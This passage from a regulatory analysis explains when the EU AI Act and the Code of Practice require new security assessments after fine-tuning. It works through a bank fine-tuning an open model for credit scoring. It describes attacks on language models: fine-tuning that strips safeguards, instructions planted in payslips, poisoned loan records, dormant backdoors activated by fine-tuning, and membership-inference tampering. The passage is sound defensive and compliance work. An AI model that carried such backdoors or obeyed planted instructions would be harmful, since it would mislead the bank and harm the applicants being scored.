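The combined score can also mislead. If hostile fine-tuning ruins a model, the attacker gains little, but the damage still counts against the safeguard. The best protected Llama scored 0.321, and an unprotected model from a slightly later version scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to show that the protection worked.

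### When a change calls for a new assessment

A result can also lapse because the developer or a customer changes the model. The AI Act's main rule on changes to high-risk systems concerns "substantial modification". As first adopted, the Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

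Further fine-tuning isn't automatically a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as one. For unplanned changes, the provider has to judge whether compliance has suffered, and judging this for security means repeating the attacks. The experiment in which 100 harmless examples undid a safeguard is a good reason not to assume that a small or well-meant change is safe.

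The Commission's threshold for companies that modify general-purpose models is a third of the original computation. It helps decide who must write the documentation but is a poor guide to security. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with about 300 million. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used less than 0.06% of the original computation. Somebody could repeat it hundreds of times without reaching the threshold.

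For the most capable models, the Code of Practice bases the duty to update the Model Report on what has changed, not on how much computing the change took. Measure 7.6, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires an update when the provider has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update and a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

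The measure can apply even if the model has not changed. Its examples include developments that undermine earlier evaluations or materially improve testing methods. A new attack that defeats a safeguard the provider relied on could therefore require the provider to update its report, whereas a substantial modification under the Act requires a change to the system itself. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. A provider that listed the publication of its checkpoints as one of these conditions would have to update the report if they leaked.

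The Code also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the provider defines, for example by stage of development or amount of training computation. A provider could use these tests to check for backdoors and weakened refusals after every fine-tuning stage, and save the most expensive attacks for the version it intends to release.

### A bank that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a bank downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past loan applications. The model will read new applications and their supporting documents, then score how likely each applicant is to repay. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so once the duties begin the bank must assess its system, normally under internal control. The bank's fine-tuning falls far below the Commission's threshold, so the bank doesn't become the provider of the general-purpose model. The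 bank is building a new high-risk system, and the model's developer hasn't done a conformity assessment that the bank could reuse.

Assume that the developer has published the results of its security tests. They covered two attackers:

- a user who tries to get harmful information by jailbreaking the model
- an outsider without checkpoints who plants an instruction in a web page or email

The first attacker matters little to a bank whose applicants never talk to the model directly. The second resembles an applicant who hides an instruction in a payslip, but the developer tested neither payslips nor the fine-tuned model. The bank has to repeat that test with its own documents and add several attackers:

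- an applicant or loan broker who submits many versions of an application to learn what raises the score
- a broker or employee who alters past loan records before the bank trains on them
- somebody who tampered with the model before the bank downloaded it
- somebody who questions the model to find out whether a particular person once borrowed from the bank

The broker who alters records shows why counts are more useful than percentages. If 250 of the 50,000 records were false, they would make up only 0.5% of the data, and a large broker might have supplied many more than 250. That figure comes from a different kind of data, so the bank shouldn't treat it as a safe limit. A loan is also harder to falsify than a web page because the record shows whether the borrower repaid, unless the attacker is an employee who can edit that field.

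The last two attackers may be the same person. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which someone alters a model before releasing it, so that it later reveals more about which records a user trained it on. The attacker then only needs to query the finished system. If a bank trained the model on credit applications, the attack could expose who had applied, although the researchers tested it mainly on smaller models.

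When a test fails, the bank has to find out whether it inherited the weakness or created it. It can start by running the same test on the downloaded model. This isn't always enough, because Li and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay inactive until the victim's fine-tuning activates them. The attackers needed no knowledge of the victim's data or settings, though the experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters. A bank that found the weakness only after fine-tuning might wrongly blame its loan records.

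It can check this by fine-tuning a second base model, from a different developer, on the same records:

| Downloaded model | Downloaded model after fine-tuning | Second model after fine-tuning | Likely source of the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The downloaded model |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The bank's data or settings |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | A backdoor that fine-tuning activates, or safeguards that it wears away easily |

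These comparisons don't prove the cause, since two base models can share a source of data and the same flaw. The bank can interpret them better if it has the following training details:

- the exact version of the base model and a hash of the official file, to rule out tampering by whoever hosted the download
- the earlier model from which the developer built it, if there was one, so that the second base model isn't a close relative
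- the main data sources for pre-training and fine-tuning, to see whether both models could have learned from the same poisoned material
- the order of the stages, including any defence against planted instructions and the layout of requests and documents used in that training
- the attackers, data, computing power and number of attempts in the developer's tests, and the stage at which each test took place

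Annex XII gives downstream developers no right to most of this information. A bank that wants it may have to choose a model with a published training recipe, or negotiate for the details before committing to a supplier. If the supplier won't say whether the model was trained to resist planted instructions, the bank should test it as if it was not.

The bank will also want to retrain the model as new loans are repaid or go into default. It can plan for this in the first assessment by specifying the sources of the records, the range of training settings and the attacks that each new version must withstand. A quarterly update within those limits should then need only the planned tests. Replacing the base model would change nearly all the upstream training. Unless the plan covered that too, the bank would have to work out again which attackers the supplier had tested against, and probably carry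 out a new conformity assessment.
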